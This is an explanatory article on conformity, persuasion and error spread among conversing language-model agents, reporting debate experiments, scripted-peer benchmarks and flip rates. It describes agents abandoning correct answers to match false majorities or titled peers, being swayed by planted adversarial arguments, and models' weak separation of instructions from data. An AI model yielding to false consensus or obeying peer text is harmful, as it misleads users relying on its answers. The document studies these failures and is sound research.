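# Conformity, Persuasion and Error Spread Among Conversing Language-Model Agents

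## How language-model agents exchange messages

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and produces the text to follow it. A language-model agent is a language model combined with software that lets it receive messages, keep a record of them, and reply or act. Since about 2023, researchers and software developers have been joining agents into groups whose members write to one another in ordinary language. In some groups the agents answer the same question and compare answers, and in others they divide a job or play games against each other. Research on conformity, persuasion and error spread examines how these messages affect the agents that receive them. An agent may give up a right answer because its peers (the other agents whose answers it can see) give a wrong one. A false claim may pass from one agent's work into another's, and a promise may change how agents play a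 game.

### A message is text in the input

Each time an agent replies, the software that runs it assembles a single text, the prompt, from which the model computes the reply. The prompt usually contains standing instructions, the task, the conversation so far and any documents the software has fetched. Messages from other agents go into the same prompt, so a peer's claim that the answer is C, an order from the user and a sentence from an encyclopedia all reach the model in the same form, as a sequence of words.

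Developers label the parts of a model's input, either in plain wording ("another agent answered") or with special symbols that mark where a speaker's turn begins, but these labels separate the parts only weakly. A conventional model gives a token (a word or a fragment of one) the same numerical representation whether it belongs to an order or to a quoted document. *ASIDE* (2025) notes that the model therefore has to learn in training to infer the difference from context, and proposes rotating the representations of all tokens that are only data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found no dedicated mechanism for the separation in any of them. Putting the instructions in the system prompt (the operator's standing text) and the data in the user's message did not separate them either. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned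 (trained further) to keep the roles apart. It failed when a few harmless general sentences came before the key instruction, because it had learned to give priority to whatever came nearest the start of the prompt. Newer models may do better on such tests, but they still receive their input as one text.

In *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) had groups of five agents with national personas discuss international politics. The agents ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The agent that opened a discussion sometimes departed from the opinion it had just given in private, although no other agent had spoken yet and the prompt had only named the other participants. The researchers suggest that the model receives other speakers only as parts of its prompt, and that each may pull the output toward the opinions associated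 with it. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the way the input is built.

### The debate procedure

Much of the evidence comes from one procedure, debate, whose usual starting point is a preprint from MIT and Google. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, ran it as follows:

1. Several copies of a model each answer the question alone.
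2. The software pastes the other agents' replies, reasoning included, into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer.
3. It repeats the second step for as many rounds as the experimenter wants, each time with the newest replies.
4. The group's answer is the one on which the agents have converged. Where they still differ, later versions of the procedure take a vote.

In one example, two agents had to find the total number of gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent immediately found the correct total, 595. The other set up its equation incorrectly and reached 225 by trial and error. After reading the correct solution, it fixed one mistake but made another and answered 560. It settled on 595 only after another exchange.

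The experiments mostly used three agents and two rounds on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023. On arithmetic, a single agent got 67.0% of problems right, a majority vote over separate answers got 69.0%, and debate got 81.8%. On school mathematics the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, but each came from a hundred problems and had a margin of three to four points, so the gap between voting and debate could be chance. A single agent that criticised its own answer and tried again got 72.1% on arithmetic and 75% on school mathematics. The experiments did not test several agents trying again without seeing each other's answers and then voting, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the messages.

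Du and colleagues also found, as a problem that researchers have studied since, that their agents nearly always converged, sometimes on a wrong answer that they then affirmed with confidence. They described the models as "agreeable", perhaps because developers had trained them on human feedback. When the prompt encouraged agents to keep their own solutions, debates ran longer and ended in better answers.

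Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, state the procedure formally. Agent $i$ gives a first answer $y_{i,0}$ to a question $x$. In round $t$ it reads the previous answers of its neighbours $\mathcal{N}(i)$, a set that includes itself, and revises:

$$y_{i,t} = \mathcal{D}\left(x;\ \{\,y_{j,t-1} : j \in \mathcal{N}(i)\,\}\right)$$

After $T$ rounds, a voting rule $\mathcal{V}$ returns the most frequent of the answers $y_{1,T}, \dots, y_{N,T}$. With $T=0$, this is a vote without debate. All agents revise simultaneously using the previous round's answers, so two agents that disagree can each adopt the other's answer and still disagree.

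### Pipelines and topologies

In a pipeline, agents work in a fixed sequence, each using the previous agent's output. *ST-EVO* (2026) gives the examples of MetaGPT and ChatDev, which write software by passing work between agents in different roles. An agent in a pipeline usually has no earlier answer of its own, so it cannot flip, meaning change its answer between rounds. Researchers can instead measure error propagation, the passage of a wrong claim from one agent's output into the next agent's work.

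The pattern of who can read whose messages is the topology, and a few shapes recur:

- Fully connected: every agent reads every other.
- Mesh: each agent reads some of the others. In the five-agent networks of *Corrupting Ties* (2026) it reads three of the four.
- Star: a central agent exchanges messages with the outer ones, which do not read each other.
- Chain: messages run one way along a line. A cycle joins the ends of the line.
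- Tree: answers pass upward from many agents to few. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) arranges fifteen agents in layers of eight, four, two and one.

The word "chain" can refer to different designs. In *Corrupting Ties*, the last agent in a chain decides alone, while the fully connected group revises for three rounds and then votes, so a difference between their results may come from who reads whom or from how the decision is made. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, each agent in a chain sees the answers of all the agents before it, and every topology ends in the same vote. An error by the last agent therefore decides the outcome in the first design but affects only one vote in the second.

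The distance between agents affects how quickly a claim spreads. If a message crosses one link per round, a claim needs four rounds to get from one end of a five-agent chain to the other, but only one round to reach everyone in a fully connected group. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) allows for this by setting the maximum number of rounds at $2D+1$, where $D$ is the longest distance between any two agents in the network. It also notes that a drawn topology may understate who reads what, since agents in a sparse star can still see everything if they share a workspace. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) classifies such a shared message pool as a separate structure, alongside layered, centralized and decentralized ones.

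### Why people follow a group

Studies of conformity among agents often borrow from social psychology, especially Solomon Asch's experiments with lines. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes groups of seven to nine male students who say aloud, in seating order, which of three lines matches a fourth in length. All but one are secretly working with the experimenter, and they give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. People judging alone err less than 1% of the time. The 123 subjects who faced the false majority agreed with it in 36.8% of their choices, though about a quarter of them never did.

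Errors increased with the size of the majority only up to about three opponents. Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two, 31.8% against three and 31.2% against fifteen. A single partner who answered truthfully cut the errors to a quarter. When that partner joined the majority after six trials, the errors rose to roughly the level of subjects who had never had support.

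Asch interviewed every subject afterwards, and subjects who had acted the same way gave different reasons. Some who yielded had concluded that they were wrong and the majority right, while others went along to avoid spoiling the results. A few who held out had come to believe the majority was right but felt obliged to report what they saw.

Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), named two kinds of social influence. Informational influence is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Normative influence is "an influence to conform with the positive expectations of another", and it can lead people to say things they do not believe. They repeated Asch's task with 101 students and varied the social pressure. Subjects who sat face to face with the false majority made an average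 of 7.08 errors in its direction. Subjects who sat behind partitions, pressed buttons to answer and believed that the lights on their panels showed other people's choices made 5.92. When the experimenters told such anonymous subjects that they were a team and that the best teams would win theatre tickets, the average rose to 12.47.

Anonymity thus reduced the influence, but most of it remained. Asch's subjects made well under one error each when they judged alone, and Deutsch and Gerard infer that the remaining influence was informational, because other people's judgments are normally decent evidence. The inference is a little loose, since they report that some subjects had not understood that nobody could identify them. Commitment also reduced the influence. Anonymous subjects who first wrote down their own judgment, on a sheet they kept or on one they signed and handed in, made about 1.4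 errors.

Training on human approval could give a model a habit of agreeing that has the same effect as fear of ridicule, even if the model does not fear ridicule. But an agent that follows a majority is not necessarily yielding to pressure, because several matching answers are evidence even when no arguments come with them. This evidence is weaker when the agents are copies of one model, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Three matching answers may then be worth little more than one.

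### One right agent that goes wrong

Suppose five agents work on the treasure chest problem in a fully connected debate. Agents 1, 2 and 3 answer 560, which is wrong, and agents 4 and 5 answer 595, which is right. Agent 5 reads the other four replies, three for 560 and one for 595, and answers 560 in the next round. This change from right to wrong is a harmful flip (the reverse is a helpful flip). The group's vote was already wrong at three to two, and is now wrong at four to one. One helpful flip would have corrected the first vote but would not correct the second. Agent 4 has also lost its only ally, the situation in which Asch's subjects conformed. Agent 5's flip could have at least four causes.

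An agent that changes its answer after seeing its peers' answers might have changed it anyway, because models do not always give the same answer twice and a request to think again can lead to a different one. Researchers can test for this with a reconsideration control, in which they ask the agent the same question a second time without showing it any peers' answers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) included this control in a debate among five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On questions where the copies disagreed, 37% of the answers changed under the control. A study without it will attribute such changes to the group's influence.

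An agent that switches to a peer's answer may be responding to how many peers gave it. To test for this, Hao and colleagues started from the same first answer and, in a separate run, showed the agent only its peers' answers, without their reasons. If the agent keeps its answer when reconsidering alone but switches to a peer's answer in this run, they call the change strict conformity.

An agent may also change its answer because a peer's argument persuaded it. The best evidence of this is an agent that changes its answer only in a third run, which adds the peers' reasoning. But the added text also makes the message longer and may make it seem more authoritative, so Hao and colleagues ran a side experiment comparing a wrong explanation written for the question with generic filler supporting the same wrong answer. Their method probably also undercounts persuasion, because when either the number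 of peers giving an answer or their argument would have changed an agent's answer, it attributes the change to the number.

The last possibility is that agent 5 changed only what it says, as some of Asch's subjects did. None of the three runs can detect this, because each records only one stated answer. Baltaji and colleagues asked each agent for its opinion in private, let the group talk, and then asked again in private. On their reading, an agent that sided with the group in the discussion but disagreed with it in both interviews had conformed outwardly. The privacy exists only in the prompt, though, and the second interview is more text for the model to continue. Some researchers instead examine the model's internal activations while it gives in, to see whether the right answer is still represented there.

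The kinds of study therefore differ in which causes they can tell apart. With scripted peers, whose answers are written in advance, a researcher can change the count while keeping the argument fixed, or the reverse, and adding a no-peer control separates the first three causes. Real debates have natural messages, but count and argument are mixed in them, so they need matched runs like those of Hao and colleagues. Studies that plant a dishonest agent or an error measure how often the group ends up wrong, and simulated populations show where opinion settles. On their own, neither of these identifies why a given agent changed, and neither do the message logs of a working system.

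No experimental design can show why an agent changed its answer in one particular case. When Hao and colleagues sent the same prompt three times, they often got different answers, so an agent that kept its answer in the control run might have changed it in another. The rates for each category are sound over many questions, though some changes are counted in the wrong category.

### Cheap talk

Agents in games also exchange what game theorists call cheap talk, meaning messages that bind no one and do not change the payoffs. For example, when two players must each choose between cooperating and exploiting the other, one might announce that it will cooperate. A purely self-interested listener should ignore this, because the speaker has reason to say it whatever it intends and remains free to do the opposite. Cheap talk can still matter when both players want to match, as when two people must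 pick the same meeting place, because the speaker gains nothing by lying and the listener has good reason to believe it. It can also matter when their interests conflict, because some players may dislike breaking their word or expect to meet again. Language models may also respond to messages for a reason that does not depend on incentives. The receiver computes its move from text that includes the announcement, and the speaker's own promise usually stays in its record when it acts, so the message may shift either agent's choice.

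## Experiments in which one model faces scripted peers

The simplest way to study how peers change a model's answer is to script the peers' answers. An experimenter asks a model a question, asks it again with other participants' answers in the prompt, and compares the two replies. Because the peers are only text, the experimenter can add more of them, make one disagree, or call one a team leader while keeping everything else fixed.

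### How often a model follows its peers

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, introduced BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions that a model answers under five protocols:

- Raw: the model answers alone.
- Correct Guidance: six peers answer first, all correctly.
- Wrong Guidance: six peers answer first and all give the same wrong answer.
- Trust: the peers answer several earlier questions correctly, then agree on a wrong answer to the last one.
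- Doubt: the peers answer the earlier questions wrongly, then give the right answer to the last one.

Nobody tells the model which of the earlier answers were right. The conformity rate under a protocol $P$ is the share of the questions the model got right alone that it gets wrong under $P$:

$$CR^{P} = \frac{|Q^{R}_{\text{right}} \cap Q^{P}_{\text{wrong}}|}{|Q^{R}_{\text{right}}|}$$

Here $Q^{R}_{\text{right}}$ is the set of questions the model answers correctly under Raw. For Correct Guidance, the measure is instead the share of wrong answers that became right. A separate independence rate is the share of questions answered correctly under Raw that the model also answers correctly under both Trust and Doubt.

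Weng and colleagues tested eleven models, all from 2024 or earlier. These are the conformity rates of seven of them, in percent:

| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 35.3 | 31.5 | 91.2 |
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
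| Qwen2-7B | 95.3 | 79.4 | 27.5 |

The Doubt column is labelled a conformity rate, but it measures a different behaviour from following a majority. The peers give the right answer in the last round of that protocol, so a model that errs there has moved away from them. Weng and colleagues conclude that models come to distrust their peers more readily than to trust them, and they may be right. The small Qwen2-7B did comparatively well under Doubt because it went along with whatever its peers said last. It also lost nearly all its right answers under Wrong Guidance and corrected 98.7% of its errors under Correct Guidance.

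Larger models were more independent. The independence rate rose from 19.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 to 57.6% for the 72-billion-parameter version. A longer shared history modestly reduced independence. When the number of earlier rounds increased from one to five, Llama3-70B's conformity rate under Trust rose from 33.9% to 44.4%, and its independence rate fell from 35.1% to 28.6%.

BenchForm has no reconsideration control, so its count of lost answers includes some that would have changed without any peers. The researchers ran the benchmark three times and the rates hardly moved, but rates can stay stable even when many individual answers change from run to run.

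A stricter measure counts a change only when the model moves to the particular wrong answer its peers gave. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, used it on twelve open-weight models and nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's lines. When seven peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models conformed in 13.3% of cases on average. The small Llama-3.2-3B reached 40.8%, and no other model exceeded 16.9%. Asch's subjects yielded in 36.8% of their choices. The models had to answer immediately in these runs. When the researchers asked them to reason first, the average fell to 6.7%.

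### Harmful and helpful flips

Following peers helps a model when they are right, so the rate at which it follows them does not show whether they do harm on balance. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, set out to compare the help and the harm within one experiment. A model answers a question and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. That reply stays in the conversation while six named peers each state an answer without giving reasons, in a line such as "I go with (B)", and the model then answers again. The peers either all give the right answer, all give the same wrong answer, or split, with three giving the right answer and the other three each giving a different wrong one. The experiment used 2,500 questions and four small open models from 2024.

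When their peers were split, the models changed 15.6% of their right answers to wrong ones, compared with 62.9% when the peers unanimously gave a wrong answer. They changed 32.7% of their wrong answers to right ones when the peers were split and 51.5% when the peers unanimously gave the right answer. Unanimity raised harmful changes by 47 points and helpful changes by 19, and Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

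Much of that contrast comes from the baseline. With split peers the right answer already leads by three votes to one, which protects right answers and corrects some wrong ones before the comparison starts. This makes the rise in harmful flips larger and the rise in helpful flips smaller than they would be from a neutral baseline. Compared directly, the two unanimous conditions differ by 11 points. The models also differ a good deal (all figures in percent):

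| Model | Harmful flips, split peers | Harmful flips, all wrong | Helpful flips, split peers | Helpful flips, all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 95.5 | 55.6 | 98.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 | 79.6 | 44.0 | 59.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7 | 61.3 | 24.4 | 39.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5 | 18.4 | 3.2 | 5.0 |

Qwen2.5-7B followed a unanimous group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong. For Mistral-7B, helpful flips rose more than harmful ones. It also lost half its right answers while the right answer was in the lead, which looks more like instability than conformity. Only Llama-3.1-8B and, at much lower rates, Gemma-2-9B show the asymmetry in both the increase in flips and the final flip rates.

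Some asymmetry would appear even without a bias toward error. Helpful flips can happen only on questions the model got wrong alone, which are harder on average, and a peer's bare answer letter doesn't help it work out the problem. Qu and colleagues raise both points. In debates between real models, where peers give reasons, some researchers have found the opposite, with agents adopting right answers more often than wrong ones.

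A less disputable result is that, when all peers gave the same wrong answer, 56.8% of the models that were wrong from the start switched to it. Errors that had been spread over several options then gather on one, which makes them harder to outvote.

Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the rate at which they switched from a right answer to a wrong one under wrong peers from 63.9% to 36.5%. It also reduced the rate at which they switched from a wrong answer to a right one under right peers, from 52.7% to 32.5%. Qu and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning, which stays in the conversation, makes the model more likely to keep its first answer, whether or not that answer was right.

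### How many peers, and whether they agree

Asch found that a majority gains little influence from growing beyond three people, and current models show a roughly similar pattern. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model chose between two words to complete a sentence, 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that some number of other participants had all picked the word it chose less often. Comparing the two sets of answers helps distinguish influence from ordinary variation between replies. When both words were ones the model often wrote unprompted, one participant shifted its choices by 22 points on average and ten shifted them by 49. Increasing the number of participants from five to ten changed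 the shift by less than 3 points.

A dissenting peer reduces conformity less reliably in models than in Asch's human subjects. Weng and colleagues kept the number of peers at six but had some disagree with the rest. As the majority shrank from six to three, Llama3-70B's error rate under Doubt fell from 69.9% to 32.6%, dropping sharply as soon as one peer dissented. But for Qwen2-72B, a single dissenter raised the error rate under Trust from about 30% to 39.9%.

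In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied a representative agent that reads five peers' answers and arguments and then decides alone on a user's behalf. The peers are only partly scripted. Models write their arguments, and the adversaries among them are told to defend a wrong answer, but no peer reads the representative's reply. Most representatives kept their accuracy with one or two adversaries, but it collapsed with three, a majority of the five. Gemma3 12B's accuracy fell below 10% when all five peers were adversaries. Each added adversary also replaces an honest peer, so the representative reads one fewer sound argument.

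Another experiment separates the effect of peers being present from the effect of their agreement. For *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) ran 22,500 trials on three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6). In each trial the model had to find an identifier by following three linked facts through about 500 tokens of random log entries. In every condition, including the one without peers, the prompt began with a wrong identifier presented as an unverified guess. Text from one of three benchmarks (GAIA, SWE-bench and Multi-Challenge) served as background, but the researchers did not score the models on the benchmarks' tasks.

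The peers in this experiment are "auditors", named after real models, who will supposedly check the answer. With one auditor, the prompt doesn't include its opinion, but with two or more, it includes a claim that they all agreed on the wrong identifier. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model reported the correct identifier.

| Model and background | No auditor | One | Two | Five |
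|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 100 | 96 | 43 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 100 | 97 | 23 | 37 |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 98 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 97 | 95 | 59 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SWE-bench | 100 | 100 | 83 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Multi-Challenge | 87 | 83 | 59 | 76 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 100% on the first two backgrounds and near its starting 52% on the third, and it almost never adopted the wrong identifier. The wrong identifier hardly harmed any model's performance unless the prompt attributed it to a group, which is the study's strongest evidence that the claimed agreement matters.

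Shehata and Li place the breaking point at two auditors. The design cannot support that number, since no trial had a single auditor who endorsed the wrong identifier, and one might have been enough. They also propose a law in which a model's independence $S$ decays exponentially with social load:

$$S = S_0\, e^{-\frac{H}{\gamma}L}, \qquad L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\alpha_i\,\kappa_i$$

$S_0$ is the accuracy without auditors, $H$ the difficulty of the task and $\gamma$ the model's resilience. Each auditor adds to the load $L$ according to its position in the list ($w_i$), its authority ($\alpha_i$) and whether it belongs to the same family as the model ($\kappa_i$). The researchers chose this form for its simplicity and have not fitted its parameters. Every extra auditor adds load, yet accuracy was higher with five than with two in five of the six rows. The researchers correctly reply that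 the groups of two and five also differed in composition, but this means the experiment does not test the law.

The study's term "loafing" covers at least two kinds of failure. On the SWE-bench background with two auditors, GPT-5.4 adopted the wrong identifier in 74% of trials, often after citing log entries that led to the right one. On Multi-Challenge, its accuracy had already dropped to 25% with one silent auditor, though it adopted the wrong identifier in only 7% of those trials. In most of these failures it concluded with neither the right identifier nor the wrong one, so it was not following anyone.

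### Claimed status

Qu and colleagues gave some peers a title such as "research director". One titled peer in a split group raised the rate of harmful flips from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered the rate of helpful ones from 32.7% to 30.4%. These effects were small compared with that of unanimity. In another test, one to five of the six peers had titles and backed one answer, while the untitled peers backed another. Models moved toward the titled peers' answer about 30 percentage points more often when five peers had titles than when one did, whether that answer was right or wrong. But five titled peers are also a majority, so this result cannot separate the effect of titles from the effect of numbers.

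Labels that carry no rank can matter as well. Soffer and colleagues told the model that it belonged to a group and labelled each peer as a member of that group or of another. Conformity to a wrong majority rose from 13.3% without labels to 16.7% when the majority shared the model's group, and fell to 7.6% when it did not. Even when the groups were a meaningless division into Blue and Green, conformity to a majority of the other colour fell to 4.2%. A human majority was an exception, and the model conformed to it about as often as to an unlabelled one. People showed the same pattern more strongly in the 1990 experiment on which Soffer and colleagues based theirs, with rates of 32% without labels, 58% for the same group and 8% for another group.

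They then added an ally, a peer who gives the right answer. An ally with the same group label as the majority made almost no difference. An ally from the other group raised the model's conformity to its own group's wrong answer from 16.7% to 21.4%. The most likely reason is that the contrast between groups made the labels more prominent, though the experiment does not establish this.

Brand names had less consistent effects in the bystander study. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the GAIA background was 37% when the prompt listed Claude before GPT as auditors and 61% when it listed GPT first. Shehata and Li read this as deference to a prestigious name in first place. Gemini did worst on GAIA when all five auditors were Gemini models, but GPT-5.4 did better there with five GPT auditors (62%) than with five Claude auditors (43%). The reverse was true on SWE-bench. There is no general effect of model family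 in these figures.

### Ability, length and rhetoric

Ko and colleagues varied which model wrote the wrong arguments, without announcing the peers' expertise. Larger models did more damage as adversaries, and a representative running on Qwen2.5 14B did better against adversaries running on the 7-billion-parameter version. In several tasks Qwen2.5 14B did more damage to Qwen representatives than GPT-4o did, which suggests that arguments in a familiar style are more persuasive. The representative sees only the text, so this experiment measures the effect of argument quality more than that of a reputation for expertise.

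Argument length mattered even with a single adversary. When the adversary's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B on questions about social stereotypes fell by 3 to 4 points. Qwen2.5 14B lost about 10 points on the questions that supplied enough information for an answer, and almost nothing on those that did not. Longer arguments also contain more claims, so the experiment does not separate the effect of length from that of content.

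Appeals to credibility, logic or emotion did not reduce the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. For the 14-billion-parameter model, appeals to credibility and logic lowered accuracy on hard academic questions, and all three lowered it by up to 7 points on the underspecified stereotype questions. Two models from one family are too few to show that more capable models are easier to persuade.

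### What invented peers leave out

Scripted peers stay unanimous however good the model's reply is, so these experiments measure how the group influences the model but not the reverse. In a debate, an agent with the right answer can persuade its peers while they try to persuade it, and agents can find flaws in each other's reasoning.

The experimenter also chooses the errors. Qu and colleagues drew the wrong answer at random from the remaining options, but real models tend to make the same tempting mistakes, which should be easier to adopt. In practice, six peers rarely agree on a random wrong answer. The measured rates describe how a model responds to that situation but not how often it will occur.

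A model may also treat its peers' responses as instructions. Shehata and Li's prompts describe auditors who correct the model's errors, so a model that adopts their verdict may be obeying them as reviewers. Ko and colleagues tell the representative to integrate its peers' opinions, which makes ignoring them a kind of disobedience. Qu and colleagues use more neutral wording that allows the model to keep or change its answer. None of the three studies varied this part of the prompt on its own, so we cannot tell from their figures how much of the conformity is obedience to the prompt.

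Models changed answers even when their peers offered no opinion. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, when all six peers said they were unsure, models changed 25.3% of their answers, and Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B changed about 44%. This condition is close to a control that only asks models to reconsider, but the peers' uncertainty is itself information, and the models' stated confidence fell by almost 3 points on the ten-point scale.

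Asking a model why it changed its answer is not very informative. Weng and colleagues asked two models about cases in which they had conformed. Llama3-70B acknowledged the influence of its peers in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B did so in 7 of 260. The difference may reflect how each model talks about itself more than how it reached its answers. Other researchers therefore use scripted peers and also examine the model's activations.

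### Questions the model knows and questions it is unsure of

*Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024), an early test of whether confidence protects a model from conforming, compared questions on which a model never followed a wrong majority with questions on which it did at least once. The researchers measured confidence by the probability the model gave its chosen option on multiple-choice questions, and by the consistency of its repeated answers on open questions. Before seeing any peers' answers, models were more confident on the questions where they never conformed.

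Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found a sharper version of this in the models of 2026. They sorted the word given by the invented participants by how plausible it already was to the model. In 100 unaided completions of each sentence, a model often used several different words. When ten participants gave one of its other words, the model's choices shifted toward that word by 49 points. The shift was 30 points for a word the model had never written but that gave the sentence nearly the same meaning, 24 for a word with a partly similar meaning, and zero for a word that changed the meaning altogether. The average shift toward the model's own alternatives ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while no model moved by more than 2 points toward a word that changed the meaning.

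The ten sentences have no single correct completion, so switching between two good words is not an error. The result is still relevant to errors, because a wrong answer that a model already rates as plausible is more like its second-choice word than like an unlikely one. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou infer that a group could lead a model away from its view through a series of small, plausible steps, each backed by few participants, but they did not test this.

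Ko and colleagues found more mixed results with stereotype questions. When the text left the answer open, representatives resisted one or two adversaries but quickly gave way to three. When the text settled the answer, accuracy began to slip with the first adversary but fell less steeply after that. Evidence in the prompt therefore reduced the majority's influence but did not eliminate it.

A high score when working alone is also not a reliable sign of resistance. GPT-5.4 found every identifier on the SWE-bench background when it worked alone, but fewer than a quarter after it was told that two auditors agreed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found only about half on Multi-Challenge when it worked alone, and the auditors did not affect it. A model can work out an answer without being confident in it, and the models evidently also differ in how much weight they give to a claimed consensus.

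*One Axis, No Brake* (2026) argues that an agent would solve the problem if it followed its peers only when they were right, but that to do this it would need to judge whether its own answer was correct. The paper reports that every signal it tested for filtering out harmful flips reached the same limit, well below perfect discrimination. It suggests getting past this limit with better-calibrated self-knowledge or an independent, more capable verifier, since either would add information that the conversation does not contain.

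## Experiments with real debates between models

In a real debate, the peers are models working on the same question, so researchers cannot control what each agent reads as they can with scripted peers. Two studies from 2026 recover part of that control by repeating the second round several times from the same first answers and changing only how much of the peers' messages each agent gets.

### Three second rounds from one first answer

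Hao and colleagues gave 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on academic subjects, to five copies of GPT-4o. They excluded the 3,852 questions on which all five copies gave the same answer and eight more with missing records. This left 1,040 questions, or 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question.

Each agent then answered again, once alone, once with its four peers' answers, and once with their answers and reasoning. Every prompt repeated the agent's own earlier answer, without its reasoning, and asked it to reconsider. No prompt mentioned a majority or described the peers as reliable. The agents changed 37.0% of their answers when alone, 46.9% when they saw the peers' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning.

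Subtraction suggests that seeing the peers' answers changed about one answer in ten, but this is a net figure. In 1,094 pairs, the agent changed its answer only when it saw the peers' answers, and in 581 pairs only when it did not see them. Some of those 581 agents probably kept their answer after seeing the peers' answers because a peer confirmed it, and others because two calls to the same model can differ.

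In 3,277 pairs, the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 960 of these (29.3%), it adopted a peer's answer in the run that showed only answers, which is strict conformity. In another 487, it kept its answer in both of those runs and adopted a peer's answer only after reading the reasoning, which suggests persuasion.

| Kind of change | Total | Harmful | Helpful | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
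| Reconsideration without peers | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Strict conformity | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only after reading reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Reconsideration corrected many more answers than it made wrong, and conformity corrected slightly more than it made wrong. Changes that needed a peer's reasoning made slightly more answers wrong than they corrected, but the difference could be due to chance. In each category, a third or more of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another, which changed how much the group agreed but not how many agents were right.

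The 37% figure depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 16.7% of its answers when asked to reconsider and 8.8% when asked to answer again. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers without peers, and it made 136 conforming changes and 84 unprompted ones. Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1% of its answers without peers and 47.8% when it saw the peers' answers, so the group made that model's answers more stable.

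### Why the vote did not improve

The agents became more accurate with each addition to the prompt. On the questions they had disagreed on, 36.9% of their first answers were right. That rose to 42.2% after reconsideration alone, 44.5% when they also saw their peers' answers, and 45.9% when they saw the reasoning as well. Over all 4,900 questions, the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 76.22% to 77.35% after reconsideration alone, and full debate gave the same accuracy.

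The two results are compatible because a vote depends only on which answer leads. Suppose two groups of five agents are each right by three votes to two. In the first group, both dissenters switch to the right answer, which adds two right answers but doesn't change the outcome of the vote. In the second, one agent switches to the dissenters' answer, which removes one right answer and makes the vote wrong. Together, the groups have gained one right answer and lost one right vote.

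Compared with reconsideration alone, full debate corrected the vote on 107 questions and spoiled it on another 107, for no net change in accuracy. The uncertainty is about 0.6 points either way, so debate may have had a small effect that the experiment did not detect. Full debate used about 7,000 tokens per question, 57% more than the roughly 4,500 used by five copies of GPT-4o reconsidering alone. A single copy scored 75.1% with about 700 tokens per question.

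Du and colleagues did not determine how much of the gain from debate came from the messages. In this setting, exchanging messages did not improve on voting alone. Debate had little room to help, because the identical copies of the model disagreed on only a fifth of the questions and exchanged messages once.

### Whether any peer has the right answer

The raw counts of harmful and helpful flips understate how readily agents accept a correction, because many wrong agents never saw the right answer. Of the 1,811 wrong agents that kept their answer when reconsidering alone, 891 had no peer with the right answer, and only 205 had a majority of peers with it.

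To allow for this, Hao and colleagues compared initially right agents with initially wrong agents that had at least one right peer, and grouped them by how many peers shared their first answer. The table gives the percentage of agents in each group that made a harmful or helpful flip to a peer's answer.

| Peers sharing the agent's answer | Harmful, answers only | Helpful, answers only | Harmful, with reasoning | Helpful, with reasoning |
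|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4 | 60.1 | 95.9 | 75.8 |
| 1 | 41.6 | 47.9 | 61.3 | 73.1 |
| 2 | 22.4 | 34.0 | 24.9 | 43.5 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 18.9 | 6.5 | 14.8 |

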